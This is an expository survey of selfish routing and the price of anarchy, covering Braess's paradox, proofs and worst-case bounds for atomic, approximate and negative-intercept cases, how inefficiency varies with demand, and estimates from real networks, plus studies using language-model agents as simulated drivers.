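Goodyear and colleagues put 18 language-model agents into the four-node game for 40 rounds. Each agent was a copy of GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, and they ran the games with and without the bridge separately. A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt contains it, so the experimenters had to decide how to describe past play. They varied the description in three ways:

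- The prompt contained either the full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a round-by-round summary.
- It gave either the agent's payoff in each round or its regret, which here means how many more points the best route would have earned that round if the others had not changed theirs.
- It listed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own.

The table gives the average number of agents on the bridge in each of the eight conditions. At equilibrium, all 18 would take the bridge, and the human average was 14.82.

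| Feedback | Choices listed | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | everyone's | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoff | own only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret | everyone's | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret | own only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The way the past was described affected the agents more than any change in information affected people in the human experiments. Summarizing the past, showing regret and leaving out other agents' choices each brought the agents closer to equilibrium in every case. The effect of regret is easy to understand, because an agent on the bridge always sees a regret of zero and an agent on any other route always sees at least 30.

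Without the bridge, the average number of agents on each road was close to nine in almost every condition, but the split varied widely from round to round. With full transcripts, the emptier road typically had about 15% of the agents, compared with about 40% with summaries. Agents reacted to the latest round by moving to the road that had been emptier, which then became crowded. At a split of 15% to 85%, agents lose an average of 344 points, almost as many as the 360 that each loses when the paradox occurs.

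Some agents described this problem in their written reasoning but did not avoid it. One predicted that drivers would leave a crowded road for the other one, and then joined them. Goodyear and colleagues present such examples as anecdotes, taken from one agent in the last round of one game per condition. Adding more agents would not smooth out the swings if they were all copies of the same model reading the same history, because averaging makes a large population predictable only when its members' choices are at least partly independent.

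Summaries also reduced regret. Without the bridge, average regret was four to five times lower with summaries than with full transcripts. Goodyear and colleagues describe regret with the bridge as near zero, which fits three of the four summary conditions. In the fourth, where agents saw payoffs and everyone's choices, the average loads imply a regret of at least 22 points per agent per round, compared with at least about 6 for the human players. Agents changed route less often with summaries, and less often when they saw only their own choices rather than everyone's.

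These agents are a doubtful substitute for human subjects. In the 2009 experiment, people saw everyone's choices as well as their own payoffs, and about 15 of them took the bridge, but only 5 to 11 agents did when given the same kinds of information. The summary that produced the closest match to the human average left out the other agents' choices. Being close to equilibrium also doesn't indicate a good outcome in this game, since the agents with the most helpful descriptions had nearly the highest possible equilibrium loss.

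Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, avoid the problem of finite groups by using a non-atomic game. A single agent, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, represents all travellers with the same origin and destination. It chooses a probability for each route, and that fraction of them takes it. This method assumes that travellers choose independently, which a crowd of identical agents does not do. The networks were not designed to produce Braess's paradox, so this work tests only whether the agents find a Wardrop equilibrium.

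When language models set the probabilities themselves, traffic mostly did not settle near equilibrium. Over 50 simulated days, it kept oscillating on two small networks. On the larger Sioux Falls network, with 528 origin–destination pairs, one of two such methods settled near equilibrium. Moving everyone to the lowest-cost routes, with the cost of each route held fixed, would then have reduced the total cost by only about 2%.

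Sun and Li then used the model only to choose which routes should get more traffic, and used a fixed formula to set how much to move. The amount shrank each day, roughly in proportion to 1/t on day t. Traffic came close to equilibrium on all three networks within about ten days. The shrinking steps force traffic to settle somewhere, so the model's contribution was to choose the right routes often enough for it to settle near equilibrium.

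In another of their simulations, adding a road changed the simulated travellers' choices although almost none of them used it. Travellers could take a free road or a faster one with a toll of 30 Hong Kong dollars, and 69% chose the toll road. Sun and Li then added a third road that was slower than the toll road and cost 34 dollars. Only 2% of travellers took it, but the share on the original toll road rose to 74%. In the standard model, an unused road has no effect. Marketing researchers call this pattern the decoy effect and have found it in human shoppers. However, the prompt told the agent to behave like a person with bounded rationality, and the averages exclude the four of ten runs that differed most from the rest.

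## Which assumptions the 4/3 bound needs

The proof of the 4/3 bound needs linear costs ax + b with b never negative, players of negligible size, and an exact equilibrium. If costs are not linear, the bound rises, for example to 2.15 for polynomials of degree four. If b can be negative, there is no bound. Players of noticeable size raise the bound to 5/2 or more, while small departures from equilibrium raise it only slightly. The theorem does not cover the laboratory experiments on Braess's game, because with eighteen students each player's size was not negligible, and most groups came close to equilibrium without quite reaching it.

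### Players who carry a noticeable share

Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein found the exact worst-case ratios for atomic games with linear costs, where each player sends all of their traffic along one route, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (2005). The worst equilibrium can cost 5/2 times the optimum if all players have the same demand, and about 2.618 times if demands differ.

The example that reaches 5/2 has three junctions, u, v and w, with a road in each direction between every two of them. The two roads into u are free. Each of the other four costs x, the number of players on it. There are four players, and each can take the direct road or a detour through the third junction. If all four go direct, each is alone on a road and has a cost of 1. The total of 4 is the optimum. If all four take the detour, the costs are as follows:

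| Trip | Detour | Cost of detour | Cost after switching to the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
| u to v | u → w → v | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| u to w | u → v → w | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| v to w | v → u → w | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| w to v | w → u → v | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

Nobody gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. Its total cost is 10, which is 5/2 times the optimum. If the two players who start at u have a demand of 1.618 (the golden ratio) instead of 1, the ratio rises to 2.618.

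If a population of size 1 replaces each player, the detours are no longer an equilibrium, because a driver of negligible size who moves to the direct road from u to v has a cost of 2 there instead of 3. All the costs are proportional to traffic, so every non-atomic equilibrium is optimal. With the same roads and demands, the price of anarchy is 1 for a continuum and 5/2 for four players.

The bad equilibrium is fragile because all four players are exactly indifferent. If the player going from u to w switches to the direct road, she loses nothing, and the player going from u to v can then cut his cost from 4 to 2 by going direct. After that, the player starting at v gains by going direct, and then so does the player starting at w. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that under a broad class of smooth learning rules, almost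 no starting point leads to the bad equilibrium. The 5/2 bound is therefore a guarantee, but it poorly predicts what players in this network would do.

In atomic games, the ratio can exceed 4/3 even when a planner picks the best equilibrium. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, cite a price of stability of 1 + √3/3, or about 1.577, for linear costs and players of equal size.

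### How a player's own load changes the proof

Let f be an atomic equilibrium with loads x, and let g be the optimum with loads y. Player j has demand wⱼ and compares the current strategy with the one that g assigns. On any resource that the player would join, the load rises by wⱼ, so the cost after the move is a(x + wⱼ) + b. Multiplying each player's comparison by wⱼ and adding up over players gives

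C(f) ≤ Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ + Σₑ aₑ · (sum of wⱼ² over the players who use e in g).

The first sum is the one in the variational inequality. The second is new and comes entirely from the load that players themselves add.

The squares of several demands add up to at most the square of their total, so the second sum is at most Σₑ aₑyₑ². This gives

C(f) ≤ C(g) + Σₑ aₑxₑyₑ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most √(C(f) · C(g)). The ratio ρ = C(f)/C(g) therefore satisfies ρ ≤ 1 + √ρ, so it is at most (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618.

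When every player has a demand of 1, all loads are whole numbers, and Christodoulou and colleagues use an inequality that holds only for whole numbers:

y(x + 1) ≤ x²/3 + 5y²/3.

This inequality gives ρ ≤ ρ/3 + 5/3, so ρ is at most 5/2. It holds with equality when y = 1 and x is 1 or 2, which are the loads on the four congestible roads in the triangle.

### What happens as players shrink

If no player has a demand above w, then each wⱼ² is at most w · wⱼ, and the new sum is at most w · Σₑ aₑyₑ. The quarter bound from the non-atomic proof still applies to the first sum, so

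C(f) ≤ 4/3 · (C(g) + w · Σₑ aₑyₑ).

If the players are split into smaller and smaller ones while the network and total demand stay fixed, the extra term vanishes and the bound approaches 4/3. The bound improves faster in the triangle. Since xy is at most half of x² + y², the same inequality gives C(f) ≤ 4 + 8w. If each of the four players splits into 100 independent ones, every pure-strategy equilibrium has cost at most 4.08.

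The bound returns to 4/3 only if each player is small compared with the traffic on the resources they use. Having many players is not enough. A thousand separate copies of the triangle have 4,000 players and a price of anarchy of 5/2. For games in which all n players have the same strategies, Christodoulou and colleagues cite a worst-case price of anarchy of (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), which rises with n from 1.6 for two players towards 5/2.

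Adding players without shrinking them leads to a different limit. Wu, Möhring and colleagues (2021), in *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games*, keep the network fixed and let the total demand T grow. If all costs are polynomials of the same degree, the price of anarchy exceeds 1 by at most terms of order 1/T and √(d/T), where d is the demand of the largest player. It therefore tends to 1 as T grows, provided the largest player's share d/T shrinks to zero. Growth in demand alone is not enough. In the triangle, doubling every player's demand quadruples the cost of both equilibria and leaves the ratio at 5/2, because each player still has a quarter of the traffic.

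Unlike these players, a haulage firm can divide its lorries among several routes. It then takes account of the delay that its lorries cause each other, and a firm that controlled all the traffic would route it optimally. But Roughgarden reports that Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses found games with such firms that break the non-atomic bounds. They published these counterexamples, which use networks with several origin–destination pairs, in 2006. Early papers had claimed that the bounds carry over, and Awerbuch and colleagues repeated the claim.

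### Drivers who accept slightly slower routes

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, the cost of every strategy in use is at most 1 + ε times the lowest cost available to the same population. With ε = 0.01, drivers accept routes up to 1% slower than the fastest.

At such a flow the variational inequality still holds up to a factor of 1 + ε. Combined with the quarter bound, it gives

C(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · (C(g) + ¼ · C(f)),

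and therefore a ratio of at most 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε). This is 1.35 for a tolerance of 1% and 1.52 for 10%, so the theorem does not depend on drivers being exactly right. Christodoulou and colleagues, who credit the bound to earlier work by Roughgarden, show that no smaller one holds for any ε up to 1.

Players who accept a cost up to a third above their lowest available cost (ε = 1/3) can get stuck at twice the equilibrium cost. One example has three populations of size 1 and three shared resources, each costing x at load x. Each population is assigned one shared resource. Its members can use that resource together with a private one of constant cost 1, or they can use the other two shared resources. If everybody chooses the first option, each player has a cost of 2. Switching would also cost 2, so this is an exact equilibrium. If everybody chooses the second, each shared resource carries a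 load of 2 and each player has a cost of 4. That is a third more than the 3 they would have after switching, so they stay.

The bound compares approximate equilibria with the optimum, so even for a tiny tolerance ε it allows their cost to be anywhere from about 3/4 to 4/3 of the equilibrium cost. In 2026 Cheng and Jiang found the exact limits on this cost. The table gives the lowest and highest costs as multiples of the equilibrium cost, and its last column gives the older bound relative to the optimum.

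| Tolerance ε | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.970 | 1.033 | 1.335 |
| 1% | 0.914 | 1.110 | 1.351 |
| 5% | 0.840 | 1.279 | 1.424 |
| 10% | 0.803 | 1.432 | 1.517 |

For small ε, the cost can rise or fall by a fraction of about √ε. For linear costs, the highest value is 1/(1 − √(ε/(1 + ε))) up to ε = 1/3, where it meets the older bound. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier result of order √ε by Wu and Möhring. Cheng and Jiang's limits are exact and do not depend on the number of resources or populations.

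The square root comes from two inequalities. One is the inequality in Cheng and Jiang's proof of the 4/3 bound: C(g) is at least (1 − t + t²) · C(f), where t, if positive, is the fraction by which the equilibrium routes would become cheaper at the costs under the new flow g. If g is an ε-approximate equilibrium, its drivers have a total cost of at most 1 + ε times what the routes of f would cost them at the same loads. So C(g) is at most (1 + ε)(1 − t) · C(f). Both can be true only if

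t² ≤ ε(1 − t).

This keeps t below √ε, and the saving is at most t − t².

Cheng and Jiang illustrate the saving with ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. Every driver passes through all ten, choosing the narrow or the wide road in each. At equilibrium everyone always takes the narrow road, and the trip costs 10. Suppose the drivers are instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the wide road only once, in a different copy from the other groups. Every narrow road then carries 0.9 of the traffic, so each driver has a cost of 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route, with ten narrow roads, costs 9. Every driver's route is therefore about 1.1% slower than the fastest, but costs 9% less than at equilibrium. This is the largest saving that the bound allows for ε = 1/90.

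The same tolerance saves only 1.1% in a single copy of Pigou's network. In the chain, each driver gives up 0.1 in one copy and gains 0.1 in each of the other nine, where other drivers make the sacrifice. The sacrifice is also small compared with a trip that costs 9.

A navigation service could arrange such a pattern, but careless drivers are unlikely to produce it by themselves. How much harm carelessness can do depends on the network. The chain is series-parallel. On a series-parallel network with one origin and one destination, an approximate equilibrium costs at most 1 + ε times as much as the exact one, and it can be cheaper by at most a fraction of about hε, where h is the largest number of roads on any route. These limits do not extend to networks that contain Braess's pattern. In some of those, the cost can rise or fall by about √ε, even though no route has more than three roads.

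### Negative intercepts

The assumption that b is not negative looks harmless for a continuum of drivers, because b is the cost of an empty road. It is harder to defend in atomic games, where a resource in use always has a load of at least 1. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs 1 second for the first job and 2 seconds for every later one, because it has to reset between jobs. Its cost is 2x − 1, which is positive and rising at every load that can occur, even though b is −1. They add that curves fitted to measured delays also often have negative coefficients.

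Without the assumption, the price of anarchy of atomic games has no upper limit. In the earlier example, two drivers toss coins to choose between identical roads, at an average cost of 1.5 each instead of 1. If every cost is lowered by 0.99, each road costs x − 0.99 and tossing coins is still an equilibrium. A driver then has a cost of 0.01 alone and 1.01 when sharing a road, or 0.51 on average, which is 51 times the optimum.

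Piliouras and colleagues prove the point with a family of games like this one and with another that needs no coin tosses. In the second family, two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same one, each has a cost of w + 1. If the first chooses B and the second A, each has a cost of 1, and if they do the reverse, each has a cost of w. The last two outcomes are both equilibria, so the ratio is w, which can be any number above 1. Four resources with positive, non-decreasing costs are enough to produce these figures.

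The same thing can happen in a non-atomic game if a road never empties. Suppose L units of drivers, with L at least 1, must use a road that costs x − L. One more unit of drivers can take either this road or another that always costs 1. The load on the first road never falls below L, so its cost is never negative.

If y of the free drivers take the first road, it costs y. They keep joining until all of them are on it and it costs 1. Everyone then has a cost of 1, and the equilibrium total is L + 1. For a general y, the total is

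(L + y) · y + (1 − y) = 1 + (L − 1)y + y²,

which is smallest at y = 0, where it equals 1. The price of anarchy is L + 1, or 11 if there are ten captive drivers for every free one. (For L below 1 it is 4/(3 − L), which starts at the usual 4/3 for L = 0.) The captive drivers' cost of zero at the optimum is not essential. If both roads cost 0.01 more, the ratio for L = 10 is still about 10.

The last step in the proof of the 4/3 bound, from ¼ax² to ¼(ax + b)x, fails when b is negative. On the captive drivers' road, the error from frozen costs is L, which is a fraction L/(L + 1) of the road's equilibrium cost instead of at most a quarter. With ten captive drivers for every free one, removing the free drivers reduces traffic by 9% and eliminates the delay. If b were not negative, that removal would lower a linear cost by at most 9%.

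Such a road is plausible, since traffic may flow freely up to some load and then slow down in proportion to the excess. Its cost is constant at first and then rises in a straight line, so it is not linear over all loads and the theorem does not apply. But an analyst who measures the cost only at busy times would see a straight line and might wrongly rely on the 4/3 bound.

### Whether a ratio is the right measure

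Piliouras and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to a player's cost under every strategy doesn't change the players' choices, the equilibria or the path of learning, but it changes the price of anarchy, as the access road in front of Pigou's network did. They conclude that a bound that depends on such constants reflects how the costs are written down rather than anything the players respond to.

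It also does not help to replace the worst equilibrium with an average that weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points from which players reach it. In the games with costs of 1 and w, this average is at most twice the optimum, however large w is. But when Piliouras and colleagues subtract suitable constants from the costs, the average too becomes arbitrarily large relative to the optimum.

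The observation is correct, but it matters less when costs have a natural zero, as travel times do. Adding an hour to every trip then means the journey is longer, so a difference of a quarter of an hour is a smaller share of it. Subtracting constants from the costs can break the 4/3 bound, but adding non-negative constants can only lower the ratio. An analyst who is unsure whether to count the walk to the car or the access road can therefore rely on the bound either way.

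A ratio has no units and allows comparisons between a village and a city. The obvious alternative, the difference between the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost, depends on the units and the size of the game. In Pigou's game the difference is 1/4 whatever constant one adds, but 1/4 in hours is 15 in minutes, and two such networks double it. No single number can therefore limit the difference for all games with linear costs. Christodoulou and colleagues define approximate equilibria by a percentage for the same reason.

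Judging a measure of welfare by what influences behaviour is also a problem. Piliouras and colleagues treat two games as strategically equivalent if they differ only in costs that a player's own choice cannot affect. By that standard, one could delete the captive drivers' delay from the example above, since those drivers have no choice and everyone else would act as before. Yet the captive drivers bear L of the L + 1 hours of delay at equilibrium. The inefficiency of selfish routing consists of costs that drivers impose on others and do not consider, so a measure that left out everything players ignore would miss it.

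An analyst who does not trust the zero point can still use the stronger inequality from the short proof,

C(f) − C(g) ≤ ¼ · Σₑ aₑxₑ²,

which holds whether the intercepts are positive or negative. In the example with captive drivers, it limits the loss to (L + 1)²/4, while the actual loss is L. The two are equal at L = 1. At L = 10 the limit is about 30, three times the actual loss.

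## How the inefficiency varies with demand and in real road networks

How close a network with linear costs comes to the 4/3 bound depends on demand. In the simplest example, Pigou's two roads, let the demand be r instead of 1. When r is at most 1, selfish drivers all take the narrow road, and their total cost is r². When r is above 1, 1 unit of drivers takes the narrow road and the rest take the wide one, so everyone has a cost of 1 and the total is r.

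The planner never puts more than 1/2 on the narrow road, so the optimal total is r² up to r = 1/2, and 1/4 + (r − 1/2) = r − 1/4 above it. The ratio of equilibrium to optimum is

- 1 up to r = 1/2
- r²/(r − 1/4) from r = 1/2 to r = 1
- r/(r − 1/4) above r = 1.

| Demand r | Equilibrium cost | Optimal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
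| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.143 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 1.053 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.026 |

The ratio peaks at r = 1 and then falls back towards 1. The difference between the two totals grows as (r − 1/2)² from r = 1/2 to r = 1 and stays at 1/4 for larger r. The ratio falls only because this constant difference becomes a smaller share of a growing total.

### Where the ratio peaks

The curve has a kink at r = 1, where its slope drops from 8/9 to −4/9. Selfish drivers start to use the wide road at this demand. Each driver's cost rises one for one with demand until then and stays constant afterwards.

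There is no kink at r = 1/2, where the planner starts to use the wide road. The optimal total cost grows at the rate of the marginal cost, which is 1 on both roads at that point, so the growth rate does not jump.

A breakpoint is a demand at which the set of routes used at equilibrium changes. Wu and Möhring (2021), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games*, report a theorem by Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini about breakpoints in networks with linear costs and a single origin and destination. Between consecutive breakpoints, the price of anarchy rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so its largest value is always at a breakpoint. The number of breakpoints is finite but can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

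In October 2026 Wang and colleagues extended this to any number of origin–destination pairs. Demand is then a list of numbers, one per pair, and the breakpoints become boundaries between regions of possible demands. If costs are linear and drivers use the same routes throughout a region, the ratio in that region is largest on its boundary.

One example has three junctions, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each cost x, where x is the traffic on the road, and a direct road from A to C costs x + 90. There are 30 units of traffic from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C, and only the last group has a choice of route. At equilibrium, all of that group goes through B. The roads from A to B and from B to C then carry 45 units each, so the trip costs 90, the same as the empty direct road. The total cost is 2 · 45² = 4,050. The optimum sends the whole group down the direct road,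 for a total of 2 · 30² + 15 · 105 = 3,375. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 6/5.

This demand is on a boundary, because with slightly more traffic from A to C, some of those drivers would start to use the direct road. If the other two groups, who have no choice of route, grow from 30 to 60, all the A-to-C drivers choose the direct road and the ratio falls to 1, so the extra traffic removes the inefficiency.

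Wang and colleagues also calculated the ratio for the Sioux Falls test network, which has 24 junctions and 76 links. With linear costs, they raised all demands in proportion and found 247 demand levels at which the optimal set of routes changed. The equilibrium set changed at exactly twice each of these levels, as the half-flow fact implies. In one region they examined closely, the ratio never exceeded 1.0031.

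They repeated the exercise with degree-four costs and varied only the traffic from junction 10 to junction 16. All of that traffic stayed on the direct link, yet the ratio still had kinks. One occurred when drivers from junction 4 to junction 16 stopped using a route, and another when drivers from junction 10 to junction 7 started using a new one.

### Light and heavy traffic

With linear costs, the equilibrium is optimal when demand is low enough. Congestion then adds too little to any route to justify using one with a higher fixed cost, so both the drivers and the planner use only the routes with the lowest fixed cost. The total fixed cost is the same however traffic divides among these routes, so only the congestion cost can vary, and the equilibrium and optimum coincide as they do when costs are proportional to traffic.

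For heavy traffic, compare an equilibrium f with loads x and an optimum g with loads y. Twice the potential equals the social cost plus Σₑ bₑxₑ. Since f has the lowest potential,

C(f) − C(g) ≤ Σₑ bₑ(yₑ − xₑ).

The waste is at most the amount by which fixed costs are higher at the optimum than at equilibrium, and this amount grows no faster than traffic. If all demands grow in proportion and every route includes a road whose cost rises with load, the total cost grows with the square of the traffic, so the waste becomes a negligible share of it.

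Pigou's wide road needs a different argument because its cost never rises. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini (2016), in *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games*, give one for any network with a single origin and destination. Suppose some route never costs more than a fixed amount, and let B be the lowest such limit. At equilibrium, no driver's cost exceeds B. A planner can route only a limited amount of traffic at a cost noticeably below B, so the optimal average cost also approaches B as demand grows.

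Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, proved that for polynomial costs the ratio tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. Their result covers any number of populations whose demands grow or shrink in proportion. They cite a result that when every cost is a constant plus a multiple of the same power xᵈ, the ratio's excess over 1 falls at least as fast as 1/rᵈ as demand r becomes large. For degree four, doubling a large demand therefore cuts the bound on the excess to a sixteenth. Convergence can be much slower when the powers differ. With two roads that cost x³ and x⁴, halving the excess in heavy traffic takes 16 times the demand.

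The limits can fail for costs whose behavior keeps changing as the load grows. In a counterexample from the 2016 paper, one road costs x at load x and the other has a cost that rises in steps. The second road costs 2 for loads above 1 and up to 2, 4 for loads above 2 and up to 4, and 8 for loads above 4 and up to 8, and the same pattern continues for larger and smaller loads. When demand is slightly more than 3, about 2 units take the first road at equilibrium and about 1 takes the second. Everyone's cost is 2, for a total of about 6. A planner would put about 1 unit on the first road and 2 on the second, for a total of about 1 + 4 = 5.

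The pattern repeats every time demand doubles, so the ratio returns to 6/5 near demands of 6, 12, 24 and so on. If the steps are much further apart, the ratio keeps returning to nearly 4/3. A continuous cost that closely follows the steps behaves similarly. The 2020 paper has a three-road example with smooth, convex costs in which the ratio stays above a fixed number greater than 1 at every demand.

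To rule out such cases, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues require cost functions to be regularly varying, meaning that multiplying the load by any fixed factor multiplies the cost by a factor that approaches a constant in the limit. All polynomials meet this condition.

The ratio can also depend on how growth is divided among populations. Suppose that 1 unit of traffic uses Pigou's roads while a second population, on a separate road with zero cost, grows without limit. Total demand goes to infinity, but the ratio stays at 4/3. Wu, Möhring and Xu (2018), in *Selfishness need not be bad*, exclude strategies that have zero cost at every load and prove that, for polynomial costs, the ratio then tends to 1 as total demand goes to infinity, however the growth is divided.

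If the separate road has a cost of 1 instead of 0, the ratio tends to 1, but Pigou's drivers still lose exactly as much as before.

### A tighter bound when fixed costs are large

Most car journeys take a fair amount of time even on empty roads. Correa and colleagues used this fact to sharpen the 4/3 bound. In the short proof, the error from frozen costs on a resource with equilibrium load x is at most ax²/4. Suppose that the fixed cost b is at least a share η of the equilibrium cost ax + b. Then ax is at most (1 − η)(ax + b), so the error is at most (1 − η)/4 of the resource's equilibrium cost, instead of 1/4. If this holds for every resource, the rest of the proof gives

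C(f)/C(g) ≤ 1/(1 − (1 − η)/4) = 4/(3 + η).

For other classes of costs, β replaces the 1/4. Transport researchers publish a travel time index, which is the time a trip takes in traffic divided by the time it takes on empty roads, so η is 1 divided by the index. Correa and colleagues cite 2005 figures from the Texas Transportation Institute, which put the index at 1.75 for Los Angeles, the most congested city in the United States, and at 1.48 on average for very large urban areas. If every road had the same index, the bounds would be:

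| Index | Linear costs | Degree-four costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| 1.75 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| no limit | 1.33 | 2.15 |

A citywide average does not strictly justify these numbers, because the theorem requires the share η on every road. A city with an average index of 1.75 can still have roads on which traffic takes five times as long as at night.

Because the proof adds up the errors over all resources, the theorem still holds if fixed costs make up a share η of the total equilibrium cost, rather than of the cost on each resource. In Pigou's game with a demand of 2, the narrow road has no fixed cost, so the road-by-road condition gives a bound of only 4/3. But fixed costs make up half of the total, so the weaker condition gives a bound of 4/(3 + 1/2) = 8/7, which is exactly the ratio in the table of demands above.

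A city-wide index would therefore be enough to calculate the bound if it were the total time drivers spend travelling, divided by the time the same trips would take on the same roads without traffic. An index that weights every road equally can give a different bound. Suppose one road has an index of 1 and another has 2.5, for an average of 1.75. If the second road accounts for nine-tenths of the congestion-free travel time, the index for the total is 2.35. The bound for linear costs is then 1.17, rather than the 1.12 given by the simple average.

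### Computed ratios for real networks

Drivers in real cities choose their own routes, so nobody can observe the optimum. Every estimate of the price of anarchy therefore relies on an optimum computed from assumptions about trips and road costs.

With linear costs and a single origin and destination, an engineer could in principle work out the optimal total cost from equilibrium journey times alone, without modelling each road, but would need those times for every demand up to twice today's. The optimal total at demand r is the sum of the marginal costs as demand grows from 0 to r, and by the half-flow fact, the marginal cost at demand s equals the equilibrium cost per driver at demand 2s. In Pigou's game the marginal cost is 2s up to s = 1/2 and 1 after that, so the optimal total at demand 1 is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

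Most studies compute both the equilibrium and the optimal flow from a map of a real network, a table of trips and a standard cost formula. Youn, Gastner and Jeong did this in 2008 for road networks in Boston, London and New York. According to Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, the price of anarchy in these networks started at 1, rose with some oscillations as traffic increased, and eventually returned to 1.

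For Sioux Falls, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues used degree-four costs for most roads and limited traffic between each origin–destination pair to the five shortest routes. The ratio was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. At the typical level of about 360,000, it was about 1.005 and already in its long decline towards 1. Correa and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Jahn and others in which the largest ratio over several realistic networks was 1.15, against a theoretical worst case of 2.15. The 2 or 3% saving in the Barcelona simulation by Hoffmann and colleagues falls in the same range.

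The accuracy of these figures depends on the trip tables and cost formulas used to compute them. Wu and Möhring report that if costs are polynomials of degree at most p and all demands are too high or too low by the same factor, the ratio is off by at most that factor to the power p. A 5% error in demand can therefore change the ratio by up to 5% with linear costs and up to 22% with degree-four costs. For a ratio near 1.005, the 22% limit is far larger than the 0.5% inefficiency being estimated, though typical errors may be smaller. Wu and Möhring also prove that small enough errors in the cost functions have only a small effect on the ratio.

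Beck, Giancola and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles*, looked for the demands that would most congest parts of the Sioux Falls network and several communication networks. In most of their Sioux Falls cases, the worst congestion at equilibrium was close to the worst congestion at the optimum. They measured how full the roads were, not how long people travelled, so this is not evidence of a low price of anarchy.

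The two measures can even rank the equilibrium and the optimum in opposite orders. In one of their examples, 50 units of traffic choose between a direct road and a detour over two roads. The optimum moves drivers to the detour, where each takes up space on two roads instead of one. Measured by how full the roads are, the equilibrium is 7% better than the optimum, but the example's flows and cost formula imply that its total travel cost is about 10% higher.

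### Estimates from observed traffic

A few studies start from measured traffic. Zhang and others (2016) used average speeds and road capacities from part of the eastern Massachusetts road network to infer the trips and cost functions, then computed the optimum. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, give the average ratio from that work as around 1.5. This is well above the other estimates and higher than is possible with linear costs. The figure depends heavily on how steep the inferred cost functions are.

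Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) estimated the price of anarchy from the trips of individual students in Singapore, who carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. The cleaned data cover the morning trips of 15,875 students. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, from March 2017, they divided the recorded travel times by the times that Google Directions gave for the same trips. They put the price of anarchy between 1.11, using times for heavy traffic, and 1.22, using times for light traffic. In August, their second paper replaced this range with a single upper bound of 1.34, based on best-case times.

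| Students | Heavy traffic (March) | Light traffic (March) | Best case (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By car | 1.40 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| By public transport | about 1 | about 1 | 1.18 |
| All | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.34 |

The figure of 1.11 is a doubtful lower bound. A route planner finds the quickest route for one traveller in the current traffic, and at a Wardrop equilibrium everyone already has such a route. In Pigou's game with a demand of 1, travellers' actual times and the planner's time would both be one hour, a ratio of 1, although the price of anarchy is 4/3. A ratio above 1 may come from stops on the way, poor individual choices or errors in the data. The price of anarchy measures none of these, so its true value could be below 1.11.

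The upper bounds are sounder, since no planner can get people to school faster than empty roads would allow. They are also loose, because they count all congestion as waste, including congestion that even an optimal plan could not avoid. The overall bound rose between the two papers because the best-case public transport times in the August figures exclude waiting at stops and stations.

The fixed-cost refinement gives a much tighter bound than 1.86 for car trips. If the students' car trips were typical of all traffic and at equilibrium, the bound would be about 1.13 with linear costs and 1.33 with degree-four costs.

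Researchers can also use the sensor data to test whether students choose well for themselves, without computing an optimum. Monnot and colleagues grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, went to the same school by the same type of transport and left within the same 20 minutes. They compared each student's travel time with the fastest in the group. Among the other students, the median difference was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, for trips that averaged 29 minutes.

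Taken at face value, the median corresponds to a route about 19% slower than the fastest. At that tolerance, the bound for approximate equilibria with linear costs is about 1.7 instead of 4/3. But some of the difference is probably luck, because even if everyone in a group took the same route, traffic lights and missed buses would still make some trips faster than others.

Two other findings support this. Among students who always used the same type of transport, about 94% also took the same route every day, so few of them were still searching for a better one. Of 230 groups that had the same members on at least two days, only 113 had the same fastest student every time. Most groups had just two or three members, so chance alone would produce a number not far below 113.

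People also care about things other than travel time. In more than 1,400 neighbourhood groups that included both car users and public transport users, those who went by bus or train took on average eight and a half minutes longer than the fastest car user, on trips that averaged about 25 minutes. In a model that counts only minutes, their choice would look like a large mistake made every morning, but many of them may have no car or prefer the cheaper trip.

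## Learning without regret: convergence to equilibrium and the bound on average cost

Most of the Singapore students took the same route every day, as people do at an equilibrium, but neither this nor the definition of a Wardrop equilibrium explains how they found those routes. A bound on the cost of an equilibrium is of little use if players never come near one.

In many games, sensible learning does not lead to equilibrium. *Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010) points to small two-player games in which standard learning rules cycle and both players do much worse than at any Nash equilibrium.

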